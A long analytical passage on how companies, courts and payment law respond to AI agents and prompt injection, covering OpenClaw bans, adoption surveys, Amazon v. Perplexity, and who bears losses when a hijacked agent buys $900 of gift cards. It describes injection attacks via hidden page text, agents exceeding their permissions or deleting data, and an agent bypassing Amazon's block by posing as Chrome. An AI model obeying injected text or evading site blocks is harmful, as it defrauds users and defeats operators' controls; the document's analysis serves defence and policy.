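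A restriction on deleting would have protected the inbox from both. IMDA recommends enforcing approval steps in the surrounding software, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction that exists only in its prompt. IMDA also suggests asking OpenClaw to clean up a folder and checking that it shows a preview and waits before deleting anything. This test takes almost no effort, and a deployer that skipped it would struggle to blame anyone else for the loss.

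### Who restricted it

*AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) reports that in February the South Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun told employees not to use OpenClaw at work. Kakao said its notice, which covered its internal network and work devices, was meant to protect its information assets. Later that month Microsoft called OpenClaw unsuitable for an ordinary workstation and said that for most environments the right decision may be not to deploy it.

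In March, when public enthusiasm for OpenClaw was at its height, Chinese authorities warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing it on office devices, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Some had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* adds that a vulnerability database run by the industry ministry published security guidelines, and that the central bank issued its own warning to the financial sector. The restrictions applied to the state's own offices and did not stop the public from using OpenClaw.

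The Korean bans were also narrower than they sound. Naver rejected OpenClaw but has given Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to its entire engineering organisation, which Anthropic says has thousands of people. Kakao, which kept OpenClaw off its own machines, supports it on PlayMCP, a platform where outside developers can connect agents to services such as Kakao's calendar and maps, as Digital Today reported.

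A company may prefer a commercial agent partly because the vendor manages the software and its updates. Microsoft points out that a company that hosts its own agent becomes responsible for the machine, the add-ons and the damage a hijack can do. Naver would have had to take on those responsibilities to run OpenClaw.

In September, OpenClaw's developers announced a free version for companies, with stricter boundaries between trusted and untrusted work, more detailed permissions and a record of what agents do. Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, says that most organisations' IT departments ban agents like OpenClaw by default. Lin cites no survey and has a reason to describe a problem that the new version is meant to solve, but a developer also has little to gain from exaggerating how many companies reject its product. Red Hat and OpenAI were piloting the new version at the time, and Lin recommended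 it only for internal pilots until its full release.

### Block, limit, isolate or accept

A company that finds OpenClaw on its computers, or considers buying a commercial agent, has roughly these options:

| Choice | Cost | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Block the agent | Staff lose its help | Employees use it anyway, out of sight |
| Allow it for low-risk tasks | People review or do the rest | A task that looks harmless leads to something valuable |
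| Isolate it | Separate machines and accounts, with little useful data | Bad answers, or a later connection to real accounts |
| Accept the risk | Little at first | The full loss from a hijack or a mistake |

Most companies limit what their agents can do without human involvement, according to a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association. Of those surveyed, 53% said their agents worked alone on low-risk tasks and needed human review for riskier actions. Another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% reported fully autonomous agents. If an agent exceeded its scope, 38% required human approval and 24% required a log entry, but only 11% blocked the action automatically.

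"Low-risk" usually describes what an agent does. Respondents named the risk of the action (63%) and human authorisation (53%) as their main grounds for controlling agents. The risk of prompt injection depends just as much on who can write the text an agent reads. Sorting problem reports would probably count as low-risk, but in the Cline compromise it gave strangers a likely route to the publishing credentials.

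Microsoft recommends isolating OpenClaw on a dedicated virtual machine or separate computer, with accounts created only for the agent and no sensitive data. A company that does this should expect to wipe and rebuild the machine regularly. IMDA also suggests using several agents with narrow jobs instead of one with access to everything. An isolated agent can compile public research, but it can't answer the wholesaler's customers unless someone gives it the customer files.

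OpenAI has accepted more risk than most companies. Lin quotes an employee who describes an internal OpenClaw agent that can take a vague complaint about glitchy streaming, trace the fault, write a fix and merge it into the company's code. Cline's agent also acted on reports of problems, but any GitHub user could write those. Outsiders would find it much harder to plant instructions for OpenAI's agent if only staff can post where it reads.

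A ban works only if employees obey it. In the same survey, 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% said they were highly confident that they knew which agents they had. The unknown agents turned up most often in internal automation (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%). Some may have been forgotten projects that IT had once approved, so the 82% does not measure how often employees defied bans.

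Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 employees want to use OpenClaw. If the company bans it, ten use it anyway on their work laptops. Each has a 2% chance a year of a hijack that costs $100,000, so the expected loss is $20,000 a year. If the company instead provides an isolated version, perhaps 98 use that and two still use their laptops. If a hijack of an isolated agent is equally likely but costs $2,000, the expected loss is about $7,900. It would therefore be worth paying up to about $12,100 a year for isolation instead of a ban, before counting any useful work the agents do. If everyone obeyed the ban, however, the expected loss would be zero.

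### Gartner's advice on AI browsers

The research firm Gartner recommended a ban on AI browsers in December 2025, in a report titled *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. In the summary, quoted in Thurrott's *Gartner*, it told security chiefs to block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future". Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that Gartner advised companies to wait until they can manage the risks adequately.

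Indirect injection was only one of Gartner's reasons. The firm also worried that an agent might reason badly and take a wrong action, make an expensive mistake when buying something for the company, or visit a phishing site and give away credentials. It also worried that employees might have the browser complete their security training. Most of these concerns would remain even if no injection could hijack the browser.

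Gartner set a condition rather than a date, and vendors have since addressed parts of it. OpenAI now lets administrators decide which employees can use its browser agent, and Lockdown Mode blocks several ways data could leave. Neither measure stops an agent from ordering the wrong item. Gartner's advice also treated all AI browsers alike, but two months later Roesner and Kohlbrenner found large differences between them. A company that blocked Firefox's page summaries along with Atlas's agent mode would have lost a useful feature that posed much less risk than agent mode.

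### What the surveys measured

The most quoted figure on agent incidents in 2026 comes from the same Cloud Security Alliance survey, in which 65% of respondents reported at least one "AI agent-related" incident in the past year. Token Security, which sells software for controlling agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, but the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. The Alliance's announcement does not give the exact question, define an incident, or separate attacks from agents' mistakes.

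Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* relabels these as cybersecurity incidents, which makes them sound more like attacks, though an agent deleting the wrong files could presumably count. The announcement lists the consequences as data exposure (61%), disrupted operations (43%) and financial losses (35%). If those percentages refer to respondents who had an incident, about 23% of the whole sample lost money.

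Another survey by the association, released the same month, found that 47% of organizations had had an agent security incident. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) also reports that 53% had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. Zenity, another seller of agent security, commissioned this survey. The 18-point gap between the two surveys' incident rates is much larger than the sampling error in a survey of 418 people, which would be about five points even if they were a random sample. The rate evidently depends on who responds and what they are asked. An insurer could not use either figure to estimate how often injection causes a loss.

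Deloitte (2026) found that 21% of companies reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents, a widely repeated figure, and that 74% planned to deploy agentic AI within two years. According to *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, the respondents were 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries, at organisations on the "leading edge" of AI. They answered in August and September 2025, before OpenClaw existed. The leaders rated their own companies, so the survey doesn't show that the other 79% lack effective controls. Deloitte also advises companies on agents and would benefit if that 79% sought help.

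A chart attributed to Stanford's annual AI Index comes closest to measuring what holds agents back. MUFG (2026), a newsletter from the bank, reproduces the chart and names McKinsey as the underlying source. Security and risk concerns lead at 62%, ahead of technical limitations and regulatory concerns at 38% each. MUFG describes security and risk as "the primary obstacle" for over 60% of respondents. But the chart's percentages add up to 303%, so respondents must have been able to choose several obstacles, and security and risk may not have been the biggest one for everyone in the 62%.

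The chart is also about obstacles to scaling agents fully, so a company that uses agents every day but won't let them pay invoices unsupervised could give the same answer as one that has banned them. "Security and risk" could cover injection, leaked data and an agent's own errors, so at most 62% of respondents had injection in mind.

### Evidence on other reasons for delay

Interviews give a more detailed picture. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, spoke to 16 software practitioners at 12 companies about why agents that worked in experiments did not reach everyday use. Four barriers recurred:

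- Agents could not find or hold all the relevant information.
- They performed poorly on proprietary code and terminology.
- Their output varied, and nobody could fully check it automatically.
- Confidentiality rules kept data on the company's premises, which often meant using weaker models.

Prompt injection was not among the barriers, and a model immune to it would leave nearly all of them in place. Seven of the companies had not moved beyond assistants for individual developers, and two participants said that for complex or niche tasks, writing code from scratch could be faster than checking the AI's code. In companies that gave agents tasks of their own, a person still had to verify the results.

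The sample is small and covers only software work. The researchers recruited through professional networks, which favoured people who already knew about AI. Participants might also have worried about injection without mentioning it. Concerns about confidentiality and injection overlap a little, since a company that keeps its data away from agents also leaves less for a hijacked agent to steal.

*An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) asked 38 people in software jobs why they don't use generative AI, and security was a minor reason. About 23% lacked the skills or time, 21% saw no need, and 19% thought the tools were not good enough. Another 13%, about five people, cited security concerns, and 10% cited regulation or company policy. These answers concern chatbots and code assistants as well as agents, so they are limited evidence of how people view the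 extra risk of letting AI act.

### Does injection delay agents or change their tasks?

Companies are adopting coding agents despite their poor security record, which suggests that injection is not the main obstacle to adoption. These agents run commands and often hold credentials. The AIRQ review rated them among the riskiest kinds, and Khan and Guan both published ways to hijack them. Yet half of the 228 professionals in another Cloud Security Alliance survey, reported in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, said their organisations used agents to generate code. In addition to Naver's deployment, Samsung SDS is expanding the use of Claude among Samsung Electronics employees, according to Edaily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) also found organisations extending AI, including coding agents, to more parts of their business.

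The interviews suggest that coding came first because companies can compile and test code, which catches many of an agent's mistakes before they matter. They have no such check for a reply to an angry customer. But these tests offer little protection against an attacker, because a hijacked agent can write correct code and still steal credentials. Companies seem to have given agents the tasks whose results they can check, including some that are especially exposed to injection.

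The evidence therefore only partly supports the idea that injection mainly changes which tasks agents get. Companies do limit the tasks, as the 53% that reserve human review for riskier actions show, and vendors have restricted features explicitly because of injection. But a rule that a person must approve every payment guards against both an agent that pays the wrong supplier by mistake and one that follows a stranger's instructions, so the rule alone doesn't show which risk led a company to adopt it.

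A survey could separate the two by asking companies which further tasks they would give their agents if nobody could hijack the agents but they still made as many mistakes. It could then ask the same question about agents that made no mistakes but remained open to injection. In the first case, the wholesaler might still have a person check supplier payments. In the second, it might let the agent handle everything except messages from strangers.

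## Amazon v. Perplexity and payments by a hijacked agent

In Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, the company behind the Comet browser, a federal appeals court became the first to apply American anti-hacking law to an AI agent that can spend money. The court treated the agent as its user's tool. Nobody had hijacked Comet, but a bank could try to use the same reasoning to refuse a refund for a purchase made by a hijacked agent.

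### The dispute over Comet

Perplexity's Comet includes an agent, the Assistant, that can search Amazon's store and buy things through the user's account. Before Comet's release in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not want Perplexity's agents in its store.

The dispute began before Comet. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) wrote that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. By his account, Perplexity agreed to stop, then returned with an agent that presented itself to websites as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon blocked the agent in August 2025, and within 24 hours a new version of Comet bypassed the block.

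Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that new browsers copy the labels of established ones, such as Chrome, because many websites disable features for browsers they don't recognise. But Amazon wanted a label that showed when the agent was active, so that it could block the agent.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The central point, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal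 Law* (2026), was that a customer's permission to enter the account did not count as permission from Amazon.

The injunction never took full effect. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused it on the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### Why the user was the one accessing Amazon

On 4 August a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel vacated the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith (2026). The CFAA punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorisation, and the Supreme Court has described access as entering a computer system or part of one. The panel therefore had to decide who enters Amazon's system when Comet shops there.

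The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon. When the user gives the Assistant a task, it sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The Assistant can't be the one that enters Amazon, because the statute covers people and organisations and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Smith concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was using that tool to enter Amazon.

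Stockopedia quotes Judge Eric Tung raising the opposite possibility at the June hearing, that the user might be handing Perplexity a key and Perplexity then going in. Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision that held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook, with its users' consent, after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith replied that the earlier court had assumed, without examining the point, that the company accessed Facebook's computers.

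The CFAA is also a criminal law, and courts resolve real ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access to Amazon was illegal, its customers might be accomplices, and Smith doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser. The claim under California law failed for the same reason as the federal one.

The decision is narrow. The court judged Amazon's chances of success on an early record and did not rule on whether Perplexity had authorisation or how much Amazon had lost. Smith left open whether Perplexity might itself be gaining entry if it exercised more control over the Assistant, and whether it could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence.

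The result also depends on how the product works. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies that run agents to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents use. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer and makes such a connection, so the same reasoning may not protect OpenAI. Perplexity's 2024 arrangement, which placed orders through its own Amazon accounts, would have been even harder to defend as the user's access.

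### Amazon's remaining claims

Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail, and Ropes & Gray gives the example of an earlier dispute over automated copying of LinkedIn profiles by a company called hiQ. LinkedIn lost the CFAA argument on appeal, but a trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. Wilson Sonsini lists other possible claims, including trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, here servers) and interference with Amazon's contracts.

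Users may face these claims too. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog published McCarthy (2026), asks what Comet's customers now risk if they, and not Perplexity, are accessing Amazon. He also expects courts to look closely at what a vendor does for its users, because at some undefined point the vendor will become the responsible actor.

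Amazon asked the court to reconsider on 18 August, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could reopen the CFAA question if it changes the understanding of how Comet works.

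At the same time, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant. Users saw a notice saying that access by an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant could use passwords and payment methods without seeing them.

### Amazon's security argument

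Prompt injection was part of Amazon's case from the start. Kaba cited reports that injections and phishing pages could take over Comet, and complained that an agent posing as Chrome prevented Amazon from managing the risk. He also objected that Perplexity's terms let the company collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security.

The Ninth Circuit found the evidence weak. Perplexity pointed out that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the risks, and said that Perplexity had since dealt with them. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. The court was deciding whether Amazon had shown enough likely harm to justify an injunction, so its ruling is little evidence of how secure Comet is. LayerX's puzzle attack, published in the same month as the appeal hearing, worked on Comet but did not involve a purchase.

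Educated Guesswork describes two ways an injection could lead to a purchase on Amazon. The injected text might come from another website, in which case the browser could in principle keep the two sites apart. It might also be on Amazon itself, for example in a seller's product photo, and isolation can't prevent that because the agent has to read product pages to shop. Educated Guesswork doubts that the risk of injection alone explains the lawsuit, since ordinary card fraud is common and Amazon does not sue browser makers over every security flaw. An agent that ignores sponsored products also threatens Amazon's advertising income.

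Amazon argued in its petition for reconsideration that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, MLex (2026) reports. This is close to claiming that Amazon is the least-cost avoider, which is plausible for some precautions. Amazon could search its product pages for injections once on behalf of every shopper, and if agents identified themselves, it could hold back their riskier orders. But Amazon can't see what an agent read elsewhere or what the user asked for, and only the user and the agent's vendor have that information.

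### Whose act is a hijacked purchase?

Suppose a Comet user asks for a desk lamp, and hidden text on a product page makes the Assistant buy gift cards for a stranger. The argument for holding the user to the purchase is that Smith describes the Assistant as a tool, and because a tool has no will of its own, its acts are the user's acts. Contract law in nearly every US state already tends to support this view. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, software can form a contract for the person using it even if nobody reviewed what it did.

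Fairness to the seller supports the same answer. The user chose the agent, gave it access to a signed-in account and benefits from the time it saves, while the seller sees an ordinary order from a known customer. If users could cancel any order by blaming their agent, sellers would face claims they could not check.

The objection is that the user never authorised the gift cards. Perplexity told the court that the Assistant has no intent "apart from what the user directs it to do". During a hijack somebody else is directing it. If the law looks for the person behind the tool, that person may then be the attacker, much as a burglar who orders goods on a homeowner's unlocked computer does not make the homeowner a customer. (The comparison flatters the user slightly, because the user sent the agent out to read strangers' text.)

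The Ninth Circuit did not decide between these arguments. The case involved agents doing what users had asked, and the holding concerns access to a computer. A user could be the person who accessed Amazon without having authorised a particular payment there. Judge John Hinderaker asked at the hearing whether an AI agent ever has intent, but the court did not need to answer that question in its opinion.

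### Regulation E and bank transfers

Payment law has its own tests for authorisation. In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. A transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it.

But if the consumer gave someone a card, code or other means of access to the account (an "access device"), that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Under the official commentary, this exception applies even when the person exceeds the consumer's instructions. Someone who lends a debit card to a relative for $50 of groceries has no claim against the bank if the relative spends $500. The exception does not cover a person who obtained the card or code through robbery or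 fraud.

An agent can't itself be the person who initiates a transfer, because the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation. That leaves three candidates:

- **The consumer**, acting through software. The transfer is then authorised, and the bank owes nothing.
- **The vendor**, whose model chose the action. The vendor is an organisation, and the consumer gave it the means of access, so the bank could rely on the exception.
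- **The attacker**, who had no authority and to whom the consumer gave nothing. The transfer is then unauthorised, and the bank has to refund most or all of it.

The third reading fits the purpose of the rule best, because the consumer did not choose this payment, just as with a stolen card. But a bank could reasonably reply that the attacker never obtained the card or the code, and only misled the software that had them. When a scammer persuades a consumer to send money, banks generally treat the payment as authorised because the consumer initiated it. OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams could therefore hurt its users, since a bank that sees the agent as an extension of the consumer could argue that the hijacked agent's payment was authorised too.

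If the transfer is unauthorised, the consumer's share depends on when they report it:

| When the consumer reports | Most the consumer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that an access device was lost or stolen | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the transfer | Any further transfers after the 60 days, without limit |

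A consumer who reports late owes more only if a prompt report would have prevented later transfers. Suppose a hijacked agent sends $900 on Monday and another $900 on Friday, and the consumer notices the first transfer on Monday but waits a week to call the bank. The consumer would owe $50 for the first transfer and $900 for the second, but the rule caps the total at $500, so the bank bears the other $1,300. The first two tiers might not apply, because no card or code was lost or stolen. In that case, a consumer who reports within the 60 days would owe nothing.

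A consumer's carelessness does not raise these limits. Under the commentary, even a consumer who writes a PIN on the card keeps the protection, so a bank could not hold a customer liable for more because they ignored a vendor's advice to keep agents away from bank accounts. The bank also has the burden of proving that a transfer was authorised. A bank defending a claim over a hijacked agent would therefore do better to argue that the consumer initiated the transfer than that the consumer was careless.

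### Credit cards and the European test

Credit cards come under a different US law, the Truth in Lending Act, which limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Visa and Mastercard promise most cardholders zero liability. But the Act defines authority more broadly than Regulation E does, so a use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct gives others good reason to believe that someone may act for them. An issuer could argue that a customer who saves a card in an agent's browser gives the agent apparent authority for everything it buys. The cardholder could answer that the attacker had no apparent authority, because the seller never knew about the attacker.

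Cardholders can also withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, whereas customers who paid from a bank account go without the money until the bank returns it. Under Regulation E, the bank usually has ten business days to investigate, but it can take longer if it credits the account in the meantime.

Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If the payer denies consenting, the bank must show that it authenticated the payment, and a record that someone used the card or login does not necessarily prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer can lose up to €50 if someone misused a lost or stolen means of payment, but bears the whole loss if the payer was grossly negligent. The payer's carelessness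 therefore matters more than under Regulation E. A European bank could argue that giving a banking password to an agent was grossly negligent.

European rules also require strong authentication for many online payments, usually with two separate proofs of identity, and tie the approval to a particular amount and payee. An agent often can't complete this step alone. A customer who is asked on their phone to approve a €900 payment to a gift-card seller has a good chance of stopping the attack. If they approve it without reading, they have probably consented to the payment. If the bank skips strong authentication, the payer owes nothing unless they acted fraudulently.

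### A $900 gift-card purchase

Suppose the wholesaler's sales manager, shopping at home, asks a browser agent to buy a desk lamp for up to $60. A product page contains an injection that makes the agent order $900 of digital gift cards from an honest retailer and have the codes sent to the attacker, who spends them within minutes.

If the agent pays by instant bank transfer, the manager must first seek a refund from the bank. The bank sees a payment from the usual computer with the correct login, so it may refuse on the ground that the manager initiated the transfer, leaving the manager with a $900 loss. If the bank accepts that the attacker initiated it, the bank returns between $850 and $900, depending on whether the $50 tier applies. The bank will probably bear that loss, because an instant transfer can't simply be recalled and the retailer delivered the goods ordered.

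If the agent pays by credit card and the issuer accepts the claim, the manager pays nothing. The issuer can then recover the money from the retailer through a chargeback, a reversal under the card network's rules. For an online purchase, the retailer normally bears the loss from fraud. The main exception is a purchase checked through 3-D Secure, a system in which the issuer verifies the buyer, for example with a code sent to their phone. In that case, the issuer usually bears the loss.

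| Payment and outcome | Consumer | Bank or card issuer | Merchant | Agent vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer, treated as the consumer's | $900 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Bank transfer, treated as the attacker's | $0–50 | $850–900 | $0 | $0 |
| Card, treated as authorised | $900 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Card, unauthorised, no 3-D Secure | $0 | $0 | $900 | $0 |
| Card, unauthorised, with 3-D Secure | $0 | $900 | $0 | $0 |

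The vendor pays nothing in any row. It may be the party best able to prevent such purchases, for instance by making every copy of its agent ask before buying gift cards, but payment law allocates the loss among the other three parties. Whoever bears the loss would need a separate claim against the vendor, such as negligence, and the vendor's terms might restrict that claim.

Chargebacks are one reason a store might prefer to block agents. A retailer that earns 5% on gift cards makes $45 on a $900 order, so one successful chargeback wipes out the profit from 20 such orders. That risk makes it reasonable for Amazon to want to know which orders come from agents, whatever its other motives.

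If the agent had used the wholesaler's business bank account, Regulation E would not apply. Under state commercial law, a business generally bears the loss from an unauthorised transfer if its bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. The business can avoid the loss by proving that the fraud did not come through its own staff or systems, but when the wholesaler's own agent is hijacked, the fraud does come through its systems. The $50 limit on liability for credit cards also covers business cards, although a company that issues ten or more to its employees can agree to accept more liability. A small firm that lets an agent buy supplies is therefore usually safer giving it a credit card with a low limit than access to its bank account.

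### Signed mandates and agent tokens

Payment companies are building systems to record what a user allowed an agent to buy. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than 60 partners. AP2 uses mandates, records that the user signs with a cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the record since.

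If the user is present, the agent assembles a basket, the merchant confirms the contents and price, and the user signs that exact basket. If the user wants the agent to buy something later, the user signs an intent mandate with conditions such as the kind of product and a maximum price. The agent can then complete a purchase that meets those conditions. The card network and the issuer receive a separate payment mandate, which shows that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

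Visa and Mastercard focus more on identifying the agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent signs its requests to a merchant's website so the merchant can tell it from an unknown bot. Visa also replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number that the issuer can restrict, and asks the user to authorise the agent with a passkey, for example through a fingerprint check on a phone. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and issues tokens that tie a card to one agent and to the permissions the user has given it. If a hijacked agent tried to use the token outside those permissions, the network could refuse the payment.

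A narrow mandate would have stopped the gift-card purchase. The sales manager would have signed for one desk lamp at up to $60, and an order for $900 of gift cards fails both conditions. If the payment still went through, the mandate would be good evidence that the manager had not authorised it, which is more than a consumer can usually produce today.

A mandate for office supplies at up to $1,000 would give much less protection. A retailer might list gift cards in that category, and a hijacked agent could then buy them with every signature valid. CaMeL has the same weakness when an attack fits within the user's plan. Small thefts are even harder to exclude. The $3 licence key that Zscaler found would fit under almost any spending limit.

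Having the user sign each basket narrows the gap, provided that they read it. An injection can't change the basket after the signature, but it can influence which goods the agent puts there and how the agent describes them. A user who asked for the cheapest suitable lamp might sign for an overpriced one because hidden text on the product page made the agent recommend it. The signature proves that the user approved that lamp at that price, but it doesn't record why the agent chose it. The agent's own signature proves even less about injection, because a hijacked agent still has its genuine key and signs the attacker's order as it would any other.

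### What a card dispute can establish

The card networks' ordinary dispute categories don't fit a hijack well. A cardholder can complain that goods never arrived or were not as described, but the gift cards arrived where the order sent them. The cardholder is left to claim fraud by denying that they made or authorised the purchase. Visa lets merchants defeat some of these claims by producing earlier, undisputed purchases on the same card that share details such as the device or internet address. The rule is meant to stop customers from falsely denying their own purchases. But a hijacked agent working in the user's own browser would match on those details too, so an honest customer could lose to accurate evidence that doesn't show whether they authorised the purchase.

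A valid mandate would strengthen the merchant's case further. Banks and merchants need some such protection, because a customer who regrets a purchase could otherwise claim that an unseen instruction caused it. The text the agent read before it acted would help show whether such a claim was true, but the customer may have no copy. The attacker can change the page afterwards, or show the hidden text only to agents.

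The vendor is more likely to have that record. Comet sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. A payment scheme could require vendors to keep what the agent read, alongside the signed mandate, for at least the 60 days in which a consumer can dispute a payment. Vendors would also have to release it to the issuer if the customer consents. This would require storage and reduce privacy somewhat, and vendors would have to hand over evidence that might later support a claim against them.

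## The EU Product Liability Directive and claims against the vendor

Payment law did not cover the agent's vendor in the gift-card example, so a claim against the vendor needs another legal ground. A customer may have a claim under its contract, and both customers and outsiders can try to sue for negligence. From 9 December 2026, some consumers in the European Union will also be able to claim under a new Product Liability Directive without having to prove negligence.

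### What the vendors' contracts promise

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what its autonomous agents, called dots, do and share on their behalf, including transactions. Users must set limits, review the agent's actions, monitor their accounts, and raise any transaction errors with their bank or payment provider. OpenAI introduced these duties in September, according to *API Indemnity Exclusion Unauthorized Input*, a record by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

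A user could argue that an agent obeying an attacker does not act on the user's behalf, as with Anthropic's similar wording for its Chrome extension. Even if that argument succeeded, the user would still have to show that OpenAI had broken a promise to recover money from it, and the service terms do not promise that an agent will resist injections.

Some contracts include an indemnity, a promise to cover certain claims or losses that the other party faces. OpenAI's indemnity protects business customers if a third party claims that AI output infringes its intellectual property. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* describes a mutual indemnity for intellectual property in Anthropic's business contract. Microsoft and Google announced in 2023 that they would defend business customers against copyright claims over AI output. None of these promises covers the usual results of an injection,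 such as stolen money, leaked files or deleted data.

OpenAI's indemnity might come closer to covering an unusual case in which a hijacked agent emails a supplier's secret furniture designs to a competitor and the supplier sues the wholesaler. The wholesaler could argue that the email was output and that the designs were the supplier's intellectual property. But OpenAI would have good grounds to refuse in an injection case, because the indemnity does not apply if the customer ignored a relevant safety feature or if the infringing output came from a third party's content.

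OpenAI also excludes beta and preview features from all its indemnities and gives no warranty that customers' content will be secure when they use them. Agents often launch as betas or previews, as agent mode in Atlas did, so customers may have the least contractual protection when a product is newest.

Contracts usually limit the damages a customer can recover, even on a valid claim. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary, a business can recover at most what it paid OpenAI in the past twelve months and must take disputes to arbitration. Microsoft and Google have long used similar twelve-month limits in their standard cloud contracts. stateofai.pages.dev gives Anthropic's limit as the greater of six months' fees or $100, though that looks more like a consumer formula than a business one. The same site cites a March 2025 benchmark by TermScout and Stanford's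 CodeX centre, in which 88% of AI vendors capped their liability and 17% promised that the product would match its documentation.

If the wholesaler pays $6,000 a year for its agent and loses $200,000 to a hijack, a cap of twelve months' fees limits its recovery to 3% of the loss. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher cap. The wholesaler's customers never signed the contract, so the cap does not bind them, but they also cannot sue for breach of it.

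Banks are taking a similar position. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses. But American banks cannot remove consumers' Regulation E rights by contract, so the warning holds for consumers' bank transfers only if the law treats the hijacked payment as authorised.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

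In American law, a victim who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the loss. The best-known test of reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the loss, P, multiplied by its size, L:

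B < P × L

Suppose an approval system for the wholesaler's agent would cost $30,000 a year, and without it a hijack causing a $1 million loss has a 5% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is 0.05 × $1 million, or $50,000 a year. That is more than the system would cost, so leaving it out would be negligent.

This calculation assumes that the system stops every hijack. If tired reviewers catch only half, the system prevents an expected loss of $25,000, which is less than its $30,000 cost. It has to stop at least 60% of hijacks to be worth that cost. A defendant could therefore argue that a reviewer suffering from approval fatigue would have clicked "approve" anyway. The victim could reply by proposing a cheaper and more selective precaution, such as asking for approval only when a message contains customer data.

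The formula counts everyone's losses, including those of the wholesaler's customers and suppliers. A company could therefore be negligent for leaving out a precaution even if doing so saved it money.

P is the hardest number to establish, because published attack success rates do not measure how many attackers will try to hijack a particular company's agent. Juries seldom do the arithmetic and usually decide whether a reasonable company would have taken the precaution.

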